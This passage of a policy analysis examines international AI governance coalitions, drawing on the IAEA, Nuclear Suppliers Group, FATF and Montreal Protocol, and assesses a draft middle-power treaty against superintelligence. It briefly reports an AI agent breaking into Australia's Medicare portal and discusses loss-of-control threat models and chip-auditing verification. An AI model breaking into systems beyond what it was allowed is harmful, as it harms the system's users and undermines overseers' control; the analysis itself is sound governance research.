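Kazakhstan signed the texts of all three groupings within about three months. In Shanghai, its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised Chinese leadership three weeks after his country joined Pax Silica. Other governments stay in contact with Beijing without joining WAICO. Days after signing in San Francisco, Australia agreed to talks with China on AI safety and governance, and Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, spoke of cooperating with China on AI in healthcare and manufacturing.

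These signatures conflict in practice over what information to share, but they create no conflicting legal duties because Pax Silica and the Call for Control are both non-binding. Suppose Singapore's testing institute found a way to make an American model write working attack software. The Call's request for shared incident reports would be a reason to tell fellow signatories such as South Africa. Under the San Francisco Declaration, the same finding could count as sensitive knowledge, and Washington might object to sending it to South Africa, which belongs to WAICO with Russia and Iran.

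Governments could avoid much of this conflict by sharing warnings without the attack techniques. A hospital in Johannesburg needs to know that a model can attack its software and which defence to install, but it doesn't need the prompt that produced the attack. The states would have to agree in advance on what a warning may include, because an institute that had to ask permission during an attack would probably warn too late.

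Conflict is more likely if Pax Silica's commitments become stricter. A list of protected technologies might require members to keep certain equipment or research away from Chinese partners. Kazakhstan might then have to choose between the groupings, and Singapore, which wants to work with both American and Chinese AI systems, would face a milder version of that choice. A shorter list would make it easier for these states to stay in contact with both sides.

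Unlike most signatories of the Call, Australia, Singapore and the Emirates now also belong to working groups with the American government, which has jurisdiction over OpenAI and Anthropic. Six of the ten San Francisco signatories also belong to the Network of testing institutes, so the expertise is available. Australia could ask the group on security and resilience to name a contact in each country and set a deadline for passing on warnings, which would fit the group's six-month timetable. Australia could then offer the same arrangement to the other signatories of the Call, although Washington would have to agree before American warnings went to them.

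## How nuclear, financial and ozone agreements treated outsiders

The AI coalitions are too new to show how states outside the core fare over decades, so this section looks at four older arrangements. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology and checks that nobody diverts it to weapons. The Nuclear Suppliers Group coordinates the export rules of states that sell nuclear goods. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering, and the Montreal Protocol phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Each began with far fewer states than it later affected, so the founders had to decide what to offer the others and what to ask of them.

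The FATF and Montreal figures in the table include regional organisations such as the European Union.

| Arrangement | At the start | Later | Latest count |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA, all members | 70 signatories (1956) | About 144 (2007) | 182 (2026) |
| IAEA, seats on the Board | 23 (1957) | 34 (1973) | 35 (2026) |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 7 (1975) | 45 (2008) | 48 (2022) |
| FATF | 16 (1989) | 31 (2000) | 40 (2023) |
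| Montreal Protocol | 25 signatories (1987) | 196 parties (2009) | 198 parties (2019) |

### The IAEA's two kinds of seat

*A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) traces seventy years of argument over who sits on the IAEA's Board of Governors. The United States wrote the first draft of the Agency's Statute with seven other states. In 1955 it showed the draft to the Soviet Union and sent it to 84 governments, 40 of which commented. Twelve states, including the Soviet Union and India, then revised it in Washington, and 86 states met in New York in autumn 1956 to adopt it. The twelve did not want anyone to disturb the "delicate balance" they had struck on the Board. The conference voted down two amendments that would have guaranteed Africa and the Middle East a second seat, one on a tied vote.

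Under the IAEA's Statute, the outgoing Board each year designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy". If any of eight regions has no member among the ten, the Board adds that region's most advanced member, bringing the total to 13. The General Conference, where every member has one vote, elects the other 22 for two years, nearly all by region, including five from Latin America and four from Africa. Most elected members must sit out a term before they can return. The Board needs a two-thirds majority for the budget and a simple majority for almost everything else, so no state has a veto.

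This gives a vote to states with no nuclear industry. In September 2026 the Conference elected eleven states, including Angola, Honduras and Nigeria, according to Kommersant's *МАГАТЭ выбрало 11 новых стран в Совет управляющих* (2026). They will help to decide cases such as Iran's. In June 2024 the Board told Iran to explain uranium traces at two undeclared sites. But about 170 members compete for eleven elected seats each year, so an average state would serve one two-year term roughly every fifteen years.

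Under the Statute, a member can also ask the Agency for materials, equipment or expertise for a nuclear project, and the Board must consider the needs of poorer regions when it decides. In return, the state promises to keep the project peaceful and accepts safeguards, which require it to keep records, let the Agency examine its designs, and give inspectors access "at all times to all places and data" that they need to account for the material. If a state breaks the rules and does not correct the problem, the Board can cut off help and ask for the materials back. It must also report the breach to every member and to the UN Security Council.

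The Agency's help has broadened since 1957. Angola's 2024 to 2029 programme with the Agency covers farming, health and water as well as radiation safety, and the country's ambassador credited an Agency initiative with improving cancer treatment, according to allAfrica's *Southern Africa* (2026). Such benefits probably explain why governments with no plans for a reactor still join.

An AI coalition could copy the Board quite closely. It could guarantee seats to the developer states, let each region elect others, and decide by majority. Kenya would then sometimes vote on real cases, and the body would stay small enough to meet often. The coalition could also copy the bargain by offering training and testing tools in exchange for incident reports and inspection rights.

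However, inspections under an AI agreement would have to focus on the states that develop frontier models. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made comprehensive safeguards compulsory for states without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers accept inspections only by choice. In AI, the states without frontier models have little to inspect. An agreement that copied the nuclear arrangement would require inspections of data centres in Nairobi but exempt the largest training runs, in California and Beijing, from compulsory inspection.

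### Why the IAEA's Board stopped growing

African states soon found that they could not rely on an unwritten promise of a Board seat. According to South Africa's delegate, the twelve drafters had agreed informally that Africa and the Middle East would get one of the three elected seats not tied to a region. In the first election, in 1957, Egypt won the regional seat but Morocco failed to win one of the others. In 1961 the General Conference approved two extra seats to correct the imbalance, but again elected no African state at the same session. The Board then invited Ghana and Tunisia to take part with all rights except a vote, which a few members called "second-class membership". In today's terms they were partner states, and the arrangement was a stopgap until the extra seats took effect in February 1963.

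Kenya's place in the Network of AI testing institutes is no more secure, since no published rule reserves a seat for Africa.

Later corrections took longer. An amendment to the Statute needs two-thirds of the votes at the Conference, and then two-thirds of all members must formally accept it. The 1961 amendment took about sixteen months to enter into force, and the next one, from 1970, took under three years. A third, approved in 1999, would enlarge the Board to 43 seats, but it is still not in force. By 2025, 68 states had accepted it, only eight of them since 2017, and 120 were needed. The number required rises as the Agency gains members, and was 96 in 2007.

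The 1999 amendment also cannot take effect until the Board and the Conference each approve, by 90 per cent of the votes, a list that assigns every member to a region. No official list exists, partly because Arab states did not want Israel in the group for the Middle East and South Asia. Twelve members belong to no region, so they cannot stand for election. Kazakhstan said in 2021 that it had been trying to join a group for thirty years. It joined one in 2025, after threatening to compete with the Philippines for a seat.

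A new AI body could avoid most of this with two clauses in its founding text. One would place every member in a region on the day it joined. The other would base the number of acceptances needed for a change on the membership at the time of the vote, so that newcomers did not increase the number needed for a change meant to help them.

Deciding who counts as "most advanced" would be harder. In 1988 an IAEA working group tested six ways of sharing out seats, including by population, nuclear power, research capability and money paid to the Agency, and concluded that no single factor was enough. In the 1990s an expert group reached a fair amount of agreement on criteria for the designated seats but could not agree on how to weigh them. States would have the same disagreement about AI, since the Netherlands is an indispensable supplier of chipmaking machines but has no frontier developer, while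 a country with many users might have neither a frontier developer nor a chipmaking industry.

Mayhew finds that developing countries have mostly pushed for a larger Board and that developed countries have resisted or delayed expansion. In the 2010s Iran complained of the "quasi-permanent membership" of advanced states, and Britain and the United States defended the existing system. Iran had its own reasons to dislike the Board, but India had made a similar complaint in 1956, when it warned that a Board dominated by a few industrial countries would create a "colonial situation".

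### India and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

Seven supplier states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1975, a year after India tested a nuclear device made with technology imported for peaceful use. The group, which includes both the United States and China, has no treaty. Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance* describes it as 48 states that voluntarily coordinate their export controls.

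The Nuclear Suppliers Group admits a new member only if every existing member consents, and Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* notes that there is no formal set of criteria. According to NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, the procedure that members adopted in 1993 requires a candidate to accept both parts of the group's guidelines in full. A state that accepts only the first part may attend meetings as an observer if every member agrees.

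The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines allowed most nuclear exports only to states that put all their nuclear sites under IAEA safeguards. India had nuclear weapons and had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and would not join, but the United States wanted to trade with it anyway. According to Scoop's *U.S.-India Civil Nuclear Cooperation Initiative*, an American government text, Congress passed a law to allow this in December 2006, the two governments finished negotiating an agreement in July 2007, the IAEA's Board approved safeguards for India on 1 August 2008, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to an exception five weeks later.

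Before the exemption, India committed to separate its civilian nuclear sites from its military ones, accept safeguards on the civilian sites, and sign an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, according to *India NSG Exemption* (2008). It also committed to keep enrichment and reprocessing technology from spreading and to bring its export controls into line with the group's. The members promised to tell each other about their transfers to India. But the decision did not directly mention future Indian nuclear tests, according to Rediff's *No direct reference to nuclear tests in NSG waiver document* (2008).

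Srivastava (2008) reports in *NSG Waiver for India* that leaders in Washington, Paris, London, Moscow and New Delhi called the waiver historic. The peace organisation WILPF condemned it as a breach of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accused the United States of "strong-arm pressure" on six governments that had opposed it. WILPF was campaigning against the deal, so its account is partisan, but all six governments did eventually let the waiver through. A veto protects a small state only if that state can withstand the consequences of using it against a powerful ally.

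India could now buy reactors and fuel, but it was still not a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. It applied in 2016, and China led the opposition. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the group has turned down both India and Pakistan each time because neither belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India therefore depends on rules it has no vote on, such as the tighter conditions that members set after 2008 for exporting enrichment and reprocessing technology. The order of admission also matters, because whichever country joined first could veto the other's application.

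For AI, the Indian case suggests a possible arrangement for states that will never become full members. A group of suppliers could give them chips or access to models in exchange for specific promises, without waiting for agreement on membership. States that supply AI hardware could organise such a group more easily than the nuclear suppliers did. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reports that each dual-use item on the nuclear group's list has between six and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

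Smaller outsiders may not be treated as well as India, which got its exception because it was a large market and a useful partner for Washington. Moldova or Kenya could make the same promises on AI and still be left waiting. Export controls also work less well on AI than on reactors, because someone who steals a trained model can copy it anywhere, and a company can rent chips in another country over the internet.

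### The Financial Action Task Force and its public lists

G7 leaders created the FATF at their Paris summit in 1989, with eight other countries and the European Commission. The next year it issued forty recommendations on money laundering. They are not legally binding, and the FATF has revised them several times. Its members decide by consensus in a meeting called the plenary. They also choose new members, considering the size of a candidate's economy and financial sector and regional balance. Indonesia became the fortieth member in October 2023, a total that includes Russia, whose membership the FATF had suspended that February.

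Non-members take part through nine regional bodies, which are associate members of the FATF. Together with the FATF, these bodies cover more than 200 countries and territories, all of which have promised to apply the standards. Delegates from the regional bodies can attend and speak at the plenary, but only FATF members make the decisions. In 2024 the FATF began inviting a few members of regional bodies as guests, starting with the Cayman Islands and Senegal.

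FATF members and non-members go through the same peer review. A team of officials from other countries studies a state's laws, then visits to interview regulators, police and banks. The team gives one set of grades for the laws themselves and another for how well they work. Other governments discuss the draft, and the FATF or the regional body publishes it. A state with poor grades gets time to improve before the FATF considers putting it on a public list.

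The first list, in June 2000, named fifteen "non-cooperative" places, none of which belonged to the FATF. Two of them, Russia and Israel, reformed their laws and later became members. The FATF now updates two lists three times a year. The "grey list" covers countries that have agreed to fix serious weaknesses under closer monitoring. For countries on the "black list", which has long included Iran and North Korea, the FATF asks governments to demand extra checks or take stronger measures.

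Banks react to these lists without orders from the FATF because they want to avoid trouble with their own regulators. In a 2021 paper for the International Monetary Fund, Kida and Paetzold estimated that a country's capital inflows fall by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP after it is grey-listed. Some of that drop may come from the weaknesses that led to the listing. Even so, the effect is far larger than any that AI summit declarations or the Hiroshima code have produced.

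The FATF put Kenya on its grey list in February 2024. Kenya belongs to the FATF's regional body for eastern and southern Africa and had no vote in the plenary that listed it. Türkiye and South Africa have also been on the list, but as FATF members they can take part in the plenary. After complaints that the lists fell too heavily on poor countries, the FATF changed its criteria in 2024 to give less priority to the least developed countries unless they pose a significant risk.

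The peer review would transfer well to AI. Reviewers could ask whether a government obliges companies to report incidents, whether anyone reads the reports, and whether its regulators have the staff to examine a model. Regional bodies would let African officials review their European counterparts and build their own expertise. Frontier developers would be the obvious ones to review first, and outsiders would learn something from a grade for the United States or China that they cannot find out alone.

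The lists would be harder to copy. They hurt because almost every country needs access to banks in New York, London or Frankfurt, which are all in member states. Nothing comparable forces a developer state to care about a bad grade for its AI oversight. A list would mostly put pressure on states that import models from developer states, and those importers cause little of the danger.

### Deadlines, money and trade under the Montreal Protocol

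Twenty-four countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987 to limit CFCs, chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans. The treaty needed only eleven ratifications to enter into force, but those states had to account for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption, so it could not start with many small countries and no large user. The IAEA's founders had taken a similar precaution by requiring eighteen ratifications, including at least three from a list of five named nuclear states.

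From 1990 the parties to the Montreal Protocol banned imports of the main CFCs from states outside the treaty, and from 1993 they banned exports to those states as well. They later extended the import ban to products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. The parties could agree to exempt an outside state from these bans if it kept to the treaty's limits and supplied the data to prove it.

Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of ozone-depleting chemicals per person a year got ten more years to meet each limit. Rich countries had to stop producing and importing CFCs by 1996, apart from a few essential uses, and developing countries had to do the same by 2010.

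China and India stayed out at first because they did not want to pay for a problem that richer countries had caused. In 1990 the parties agreed to set up a Multilateral Fund that pays developing countries the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Trade restrictions were coming into effect in the same years, so it is hard to tell how much the money and the threat of restrictions each influenced them.

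The fund's Executive Committee has fourteen members, seven from developing countries and seven from other countries. If they cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority in each group, so neither donors nor recipients can set the terms alone. The parties gave the fund a budget of $965 million for 2024 to 2026.

The parties can also tighten the treaty quickly by "adjusting" the limits on chemicals it already covers. If they cannot reach consensus, they can adopt an adjustment by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority in both groups. It binds every party, including those that voted against it, about six months after the official notice, without national ratification. The 1987 text required only a 50 per cent cut in CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 the parties agreed to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for rich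 countries forward to 1996. Membership grew fast over the same period.

Adding a new group of chemicals takes longer because it requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The parties adopted one in Kigali in 2016 to cut HFCs, which had replaced CFCs but warm the climate. Eight years later, dozens had not ratified the amendment.

The adjustment rule would suit an AI treaty better than any other part of these four precedents. Computing thresholds become outdated quickly, and changing them through the IAEA's procedure could take decades. Parties could instead agree once on what to limit and then let a special majority change the figure. Governments would probably not let that majority impose new duties, and the Montreal parties did not allow it either. The fund's divided committee could also work for AI, with half the seats for developer states and half for the other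 parties. The money would go to testing institutes and incident teams, since most outsiders have no factories to convert. A later proposal for an AI treaty borrows the trade restrictions.

The economics of restricting frontier AI differ from those of phasing out CFCs. Chemical companies had or expected substitutes for CFCs, and some stood to profit from selling them. A developer that stops training a more capable model has no equally profitable replacement to sell. The parties to an AI treaty would also want to keep most of the technology, so they would have to separate dangerous uses from valuable ones in a way that a ban on CFCs never required.

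### Counting uranium and judging a model

The nuclear, financial and ozone agreements cover things that can be measured or recorded, but there is no agreed number for how dangerous an AI model is. Inspectors can weigh uranium and compare it with the records. Banks keep a record of each transfer, even if the criminal behind it uses a false name. Countries under the Montreal Protocol report how many tonnes of each chemical they make, import and export, and multiply each amount by a number that expresses how much damage a tonne does to the ozone layer.

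Computing power is the nearest substitute. Belfield explains that governments use it because they often learn what a model can do only after a company has trained or even released it, and by then thieves may have stolen it. The amount of computation is known in advance and depends on chips and buildings that are hard to hide. He expected that by 2030 a training run could need tens of millions of advanced chips and about 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses. At that scale, an agency could keep accounts for chips much as the IAEA does for uranium.

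He also describes a possible way to check those accounts. An auditor would send a cryptographic puzzle to random chips, and a chip that did not answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn whether a chip was in use without seeing what it was computing, which would protect trade secrets and could make inspections easier for developer states to accept.

Belfield acknowledges that the approach depends on capability continuing to follow computing power. Better algorithms would let a company reach a dangerous level of capability with fewer chips, and training spread over many sites would be harder to find. Even if the trend holds, counting chips would not distinguish Claude Fable 5 from Mythos 5, which shared one underlying model, although Anthropic offered only Fable 5 to the public.

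Counting did not always work for physical goods either. In 2018, scientists who measured the atmosphere reported that emissions of one CFC had risen, although countries were reporting almost no production. Later research traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions then fell. Anyone with the right instruments could detect the chemical in the air. A secret training run leaves no such trace in other countries until somebody uses the model, and an outside state may first learn of the run from an attack on one of its servers.

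The FATF offers the most useful approach to this difficulty because it has never been able to measure its real target, the amount of money criminals launder. Its reviewers instead use documents and interviews to judge whether a government has sound rules and whether officials apply them. An AI body could count chips where that is possible and use peer review for the rest. Reviewers could find out why OpenAI's warning about the Medicare breach took nine days to reach Australia's AI Safety Institute without access to a model.

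## A draft treaty among middle powers

ControlAI, a campaign group, and Conjecture, an AI safety company, want middle powers to deter every state from developing artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Their draft treaty would restrict trade with non-members, as the Montreal Protocol did. Middle powers would found this coalition themselves, whereas in most existing coalitions the founders decide how large a part states outside the group may play. They would use the trade restrictions to press the United States and China to join. No government appears to have adopted the draft.

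### Why the drafters want middle powers to act

The drafters set out their reasons in an earlier paper, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*. They argue that if AI takes over most AI research, the state with the best AI will also improve it fastest, so its lead can only grow. A race between developer states would then end in one of three ways: one state gains lasting dominance over all others, people lose control of the AI, or a state falling behind starts a war to stop the leader.

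A middle power has little chance of winning such a race and cannot stop it alone. It could ally itself with one developer state and hope for the best, a strategy the drafters call the "Vassal's Wager". Even if the ally won and kept control of its AI, the middle power would have no protection against the ally.

The argument depends on AI automating the main steps of AI research. The drafters consider the future much harder to predict if progress levels off before then, and a government would in that case have less reason to accept a treaty with severe penalties.

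### What members would have to do

The draft covers only the pressure on outsiders. It relies on a separate verification framework, which members and newcomers would accept, to limit AI research and check compliance. One candidate is in a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. According to MIRI's *Summary*, that treaty includes verification methods for governments that do not trust each other.

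The pressure on a state outside the framework would increase with the danger of its research:

1. Members would control exports of AI-related hardware and software to non-members, and restrict imports of AI services from them.
2. If a non-member began dangerous research, members would tighten the export controls and add targeted sanctions.
3. For more dangerous research, they would impose broad embargoes and finally cut all economic ties.
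4. In extreme cases, members could treat the research as an imminent threat comparable to an armed attack and claim a right to self-defence.

The last step is legally doubtful. The UN Charter recognises self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and lawyers disagree about how far it allows a state to strike first. A group of states cannot change the Charter for everyone else by agreeing that a training run counts as an attack.

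Members would agree in advance on the penalty for each type of breach, and all would impose it together. This would leave less to negotiate in a crisis and warn the other side of the consequences. But someone would still have to establish that a breach had happened, possibly inside a country that admits no inspectors, and a member afraid of retaliation would have a strong incentive to doubt the evidence.

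The agreement would take effect once its signatories accounted for at least 20 per cent of the world's GDP and 20 per cent of its population. Until then, no signatory would have to impose penalties, so a government could sign early without facing the United States or China almost alone.

The population requirement would be harder to meet. The 20 countries that launched the Call for Control in September 2026 have roughly 15 per cent of the world's GDP but only about 6 per cent of its people. The EU and India together would just about meet both requirements. Without India, the coalition would need several countries such as Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria, so a group of rich states could not start it alone. But the requirement does not ensure that members control anything AI developers need, whereas the Montreal Protocol could not take effect without large users of the chemicals it controlled.

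### Why coalitions without penalties stay small

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett studied when a treaty would hold together if states were tempted to enjoy its benefits without joining and no court or police force could make them stay. In his models, a large coalition lasts only if cooperation achieves little more than the states would achieve separately, and otherwise only a few states stay.

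In a simple version of the model, each unit of effort by any state gives every state a benefit of 1, and each state bears a burden equal to half the square of its own effort. A state acting alone makes one unit of effort, because any more would add more to its burden than to its benefit. Members of a coalition also count the benefits to each other, so each member makes three units of effort in a coalition of three and ten in a coalition of ten. A member that leaves goes back to one unit, and the remaining members reduce their effort because the coalition is smaller.

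| Members | Effort by each | Benefit a state loses by leaving | Cost it saves by leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 18 | 49.5 |

A state that leaves a coalition of *k* members loses benefits of 2*k* − 2 and saves costs of (*k*² − 1)/2. The savings exceed the lost benefits when the coalition has four or more members, so it shrinks to three.

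In the model, states reduce their own pollution. Most middle powers have no frontier training runs to stop, so they would contribute by imposing sanctions and enduring retaliation. They would still be tempted to leave the work to others, as states in the model are. Kenya, for example, would be just as safe from superintelligence if it left the sanctions to Germany and Canada and kept buying American AI services.

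Fear of a common disaster might hold a coalition together better than this model suggests. In *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes* (2013), Barrett found that states can coordinate to stay below a dangerous threshold if they know where it is and the benefits of avoiding it are high enough, but that cooperation usually collapses if they are unsure where it is. A treaty on superintelligence falls under the second, harder case, because nobody knows how much more capable AI can become before people lose control of it.

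### Making outsiders pay

William Nordhaus proposed a remedy in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members of his club would agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. A state that stayed out would still benefit from the cleaner air, but its exports to members would face the tariff. In his model of 15 regions, no climate coalition lasted without a tariff. A club that asks more of its members also needs a higher tariff. At a low carbon price, a tariff of a few per cent was enough to bring in every region, but at $100 a tonne, some regions stayed out even with a tariff of 10 per cent.

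A hypothetical example shows how this could work for AI. Suppose joining costs a state 0.3 per cent of its GDP, and a non-member loses 10 per cent of the value of its trade with members. The state joins if that trade is worth more than 3 per cent of its GDP, because staying out would then cost more than joining. At 4 per cent, staying out costs 0.4 per cent of GDP and the state joins, while at 1.5 per cent it costs only 0.15 per cent and the state stays out.

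Each new member raises the cost for the states still outside. In the table, three states decide one after another.

| State | Trade with members when it decides, as a share of GDP | Loss if it stays out | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% with the founders | 0.40% | Joins |
| B | 1.5% with the founders and 2% with A | 0.35% | Joins |
| C | 0.5% with the founders, 1% with A and 1.2% with B | 0.27% | Stays out |

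State B would have stayed out if A had not joined first. State C shows that the process can stop before every state has joined. It can also reverse, since B would want to leave if A left.

A smaller penalty would raise the threshold. If non-members lost 5 per cent of the value of their trade with members, only states whose trade with members exceeded 6 per cent of GDP would join. The draft treaty's first restrictions cover only AI goods and services, a small part of most countries' trade, so the initial penalty could be far below 10 per cent. The founders would also need a reason to join other than trade penalties, because there would be no members yet to impose them.

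### Whether the developer states would give in

The drafters hope that growing membership will eventually draw in the United States and China, since either could isolate and badly weaken the other by joining. But joining would cost a developer state much more than 0.3 per cent of GDP, because it would have to give up the race for superintelligence. If it valued staying in the race at 3 per cent of GDP and its trade with members at 10 per cent, the members would have to cut off more than 30 per cent of that trade to make joining the cheaper choice. The draft allows them to escalate to embargoes, but they would lose a lot of trade too.

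The drafters accept that timing could decide the outcome. A government that believes superintelligence is a few years away might endure complete economic isolation for a chance to win the race to build it. Alex Amadori, one of the drafters, wrote in reply to a critic that he would be surprised if a coalition formed early enough to avoid using any of the penalties. He thinks the harsher economic measures could slow the developer states' programmes while middle powers got "more serious with their military deterrence". This is alarming for a government undecided about joining, because the treaty could lead to a military confrontation with a nuclear power.

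### Testing as the price of market access

Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose a much milder use of trade. According to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), which summarises their Project Syndicate article, they want countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members to combine their markets. A company could sell there only if it met agreed safety requirements, including testing before deployment and independent audits. The governments would also share testing facilities and a system for monitoring and reporting incidents. LaForge and Orr want this group to prepare a common agenda, with clear limits on frontier development, for the Geneva summit in June 2027.

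Their plan requires less, so a smaller penalty could be enough. To keep its customers in Tokyo or São Paulo, a developer would only have to pay for tests and audits, not give up its most valuable project. But the governments would first have to turn the conditions into law. In the 20 jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, only 22 per cent of the relevant provisions are binding, and almost none of the bodies that evaluate AI can act on what they find.

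It is also uncertain how much such conditions would change the models themselves. Schwab and colleagues describe two opposing views. One is that a company can sell the same model everywhere and supply more paperwork where the law demands it. Data protection was different, because companies had to rebuild their systems to comply with European law and then had little reason to keep a second, weaker version. The other is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI apply to the model itself, so making a separate model for each market would cost too much, and the European standard would become the global one for companies that signed the code.

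Each view could be right about a different duty. A risk report for Brazil changes nothing for users in Kenya, but a company that repairs a dangerous flaw for Brazil will probably repair it everywhere. Neither duty would cover an agent that never goes on sale, such as the one that broke into Australia's Medicare portal. The coalition could close this gap by attaching some conditions to the company instead of the product. For example, it could require any developer that wants to sell in a member state to report break-ins by its internal agents within three days.

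### Control over chip-making equipment

Chip-making equipment is middle powers' strongest source of leverage, especially the lithography machines for the most advanced chips, which only ASML makes. MIRI's researchers argue that a treaty against superintelligence does not need every country, because a coalition that controls advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access can deter the rest. Without the United States, however, a middle-power coalition would control only part of these resources.

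Refusing to sell new machines would also work slowly, because factories could keep using the machines they have and developers already own large numbers of chips. Refusing to service existing machines would have an effect sooner. The drafters expect the developer states to build their own supply chains within a few years, so this leverage would gradually weaken, and using it would speed up that work.

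The supplier countries also depend on the United States. Brookings notes that American export rules cover some equipment made abroad with American technology. ASML makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in San Diego. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, relies on American support against China and would be very unlikely to join a boycott of the United States. Brookings recommends that middle powers treat mutual dependence as a reason for restraint on both sides, and that they not use their place in the supply chain to apply pressure at all, because this would provoke the confrontation they want to avoid.

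The coalition's export controls could also damage existing agreements. Bodies such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group base their rules on shared security concerns and do not single out countries. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms and conflict, warns that controls aimed at specific states could undermine these bodies' legitimacy. The draft would partly avoid this problem by applying the same conditions to every non-member, although it would still be obvious which two countries it was meant for.

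### Dependence and retaliation

Middle powers need American chips and models more than American companies need any one of their markets. If members restricted AI services from the United States, they would lose access to the best models, much as foreign users lost access to Claude Fable 5 in June.

Brookings expects that even a cautious effort by middle powers to develop AI together could also lead Washington to threaten licence conditions on advanced chips, stricter terms for cloud services or tariffs on semiconductors. Washington could also use security ties to discourage states from taking part. The US government has already considered demanding exclusivity. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 countries behind an American statement on AI opportunity. According to Brookings, the draft barred them from combining the Pax Silica Declaration with membership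 in "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It is unclear whether the department sent the letter. The immediate target was China's World AI Cooperation Organization, but the wording could easily cover a treaty that imposed trade penalties on the United States.

In the joining example, US retaliation that cost one member 0.5 per cent of its GDP would raise that state's total cost of membership to 0.8 per cent. It would stay only if its trade with the other members was worth more than 8 per cent of GDP. If ten members of equal size shared the loss from retaliation, each would lose 0.05 per cent, and the threshold would fall to 3.5 per cent. Having all members act together is meant to spread retaliation, but the United States could still choose whom to punish. A fund that compensated the targeted state would do more to share the loss.

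A critic gave the drafters a similar warning, that the United States could pressure members one by one and make leaving early attractive. Amadori called this a good point and said they had not had time to address it in the first version. He suggested very heavy penalties for leaving, but thought that members would mainly need a deep conviction that superintelligence threatened them. Heavy penalties could make governments more afraid to join, especially since their successors might not share that conviction.

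The United States could also reward countries for staying out of the coalition. According to Chatham House, the United Arab Emirates stopped pursuing full technological independence in return for privileged access to American AI and large investments in infrastructure. The UAE had capital and energy to offer. Poorer countries could not expect such good terms, so they may have more to gain from a coalition than the states whose trade would give the coalition power.

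### Building frontier models together

If dependence is the main weakness, middle powers could try to reduce it by building their own models. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that they pool computing power, researchers and data in a joint programme, with CERN and Airbus as precedents. It argues that partners can share the cost of training a model, which is the same whether one country uses it or twenty, although the cost of running it grows with the number of users.

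They estimate that the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power, China 15 per cent and the EU 5 per cent. They also project how fast the costs of leading the field will rise:

| Year | Leading training run | Leading computing cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.5 billion | $3 billion |
| 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 2027 | $2.8 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 2028 | $6.6 billion | $20.6 billion |

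On these figures, a group of rich countries could afford one leading cluster. The European Commission hopes to raise more than enough for one through its gigafactory plan, but it would split the money among several sites. The projections may be too low, given what the largest American companies plan to spend this year. Abecassis and colleagues counted on five gigafactories with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027, but the tender opened only a few months ago.

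Abecassis and colleagues are more optimistic about talent. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That count includes people who left for California years ago, many of whom Abecassis and colleagues hope would return for high salaries and a shared public purpose. The partners could also share the cost of expert-labelled data, which is expensive and mostly privately held. They would not need to match American spending if they chose more efficient methods and concentrated on reliability, for which banks and hospitals might pay extra.

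Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, advises middle powers against building frontier models because catching up with the United States looks very hard. It recommends they instead build things that powerful AI will need, such as factories, robots and batteries. This seems the safer investment, since a country with useful factories still has something to bargain with even if its models fall behind. But this investment would not protect the country from losing access to American models, which is the problem the joint programme is meant to solve.

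Joint development can win political support more easily than a treaty with sanctions. *Capability club*, a proposal from the European foreign policy think tank ECFR, suggests that middle powers start with development because most of them currently have little interest in regulating AI together. Partners would provide money and access to their own computers in return for use of the EU's gigafactories. Poorer countries could then choose a supplier other than the United States or China.

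A joint programme would fit badly with a treaty against superintelligence, because the partners would be trying to reach the frontier while telling the United States and China to stop advancing it. The partners could accept inspections of their own training runs and stop short of superintelligence, but the developer states might still suspect that the treaty was meant to help a rival catch up. They would be less suspicious of a programme that fell far behind, but it would also give the partners less independence.

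### Leicht's case against outside pressure

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht argues that middle powers should give up trying to control how the United States and China develop AI. He thinks the draft treaty gives an honest account of what outside pressure would require, but considers it an "impossible sell" because it has no safe way out and members would gain greatly by defecting. He describes it as threatening to sabotage critical digital infrastructure, while the drafters' summary refers to sanctions and, in extreme cases, self-defence.

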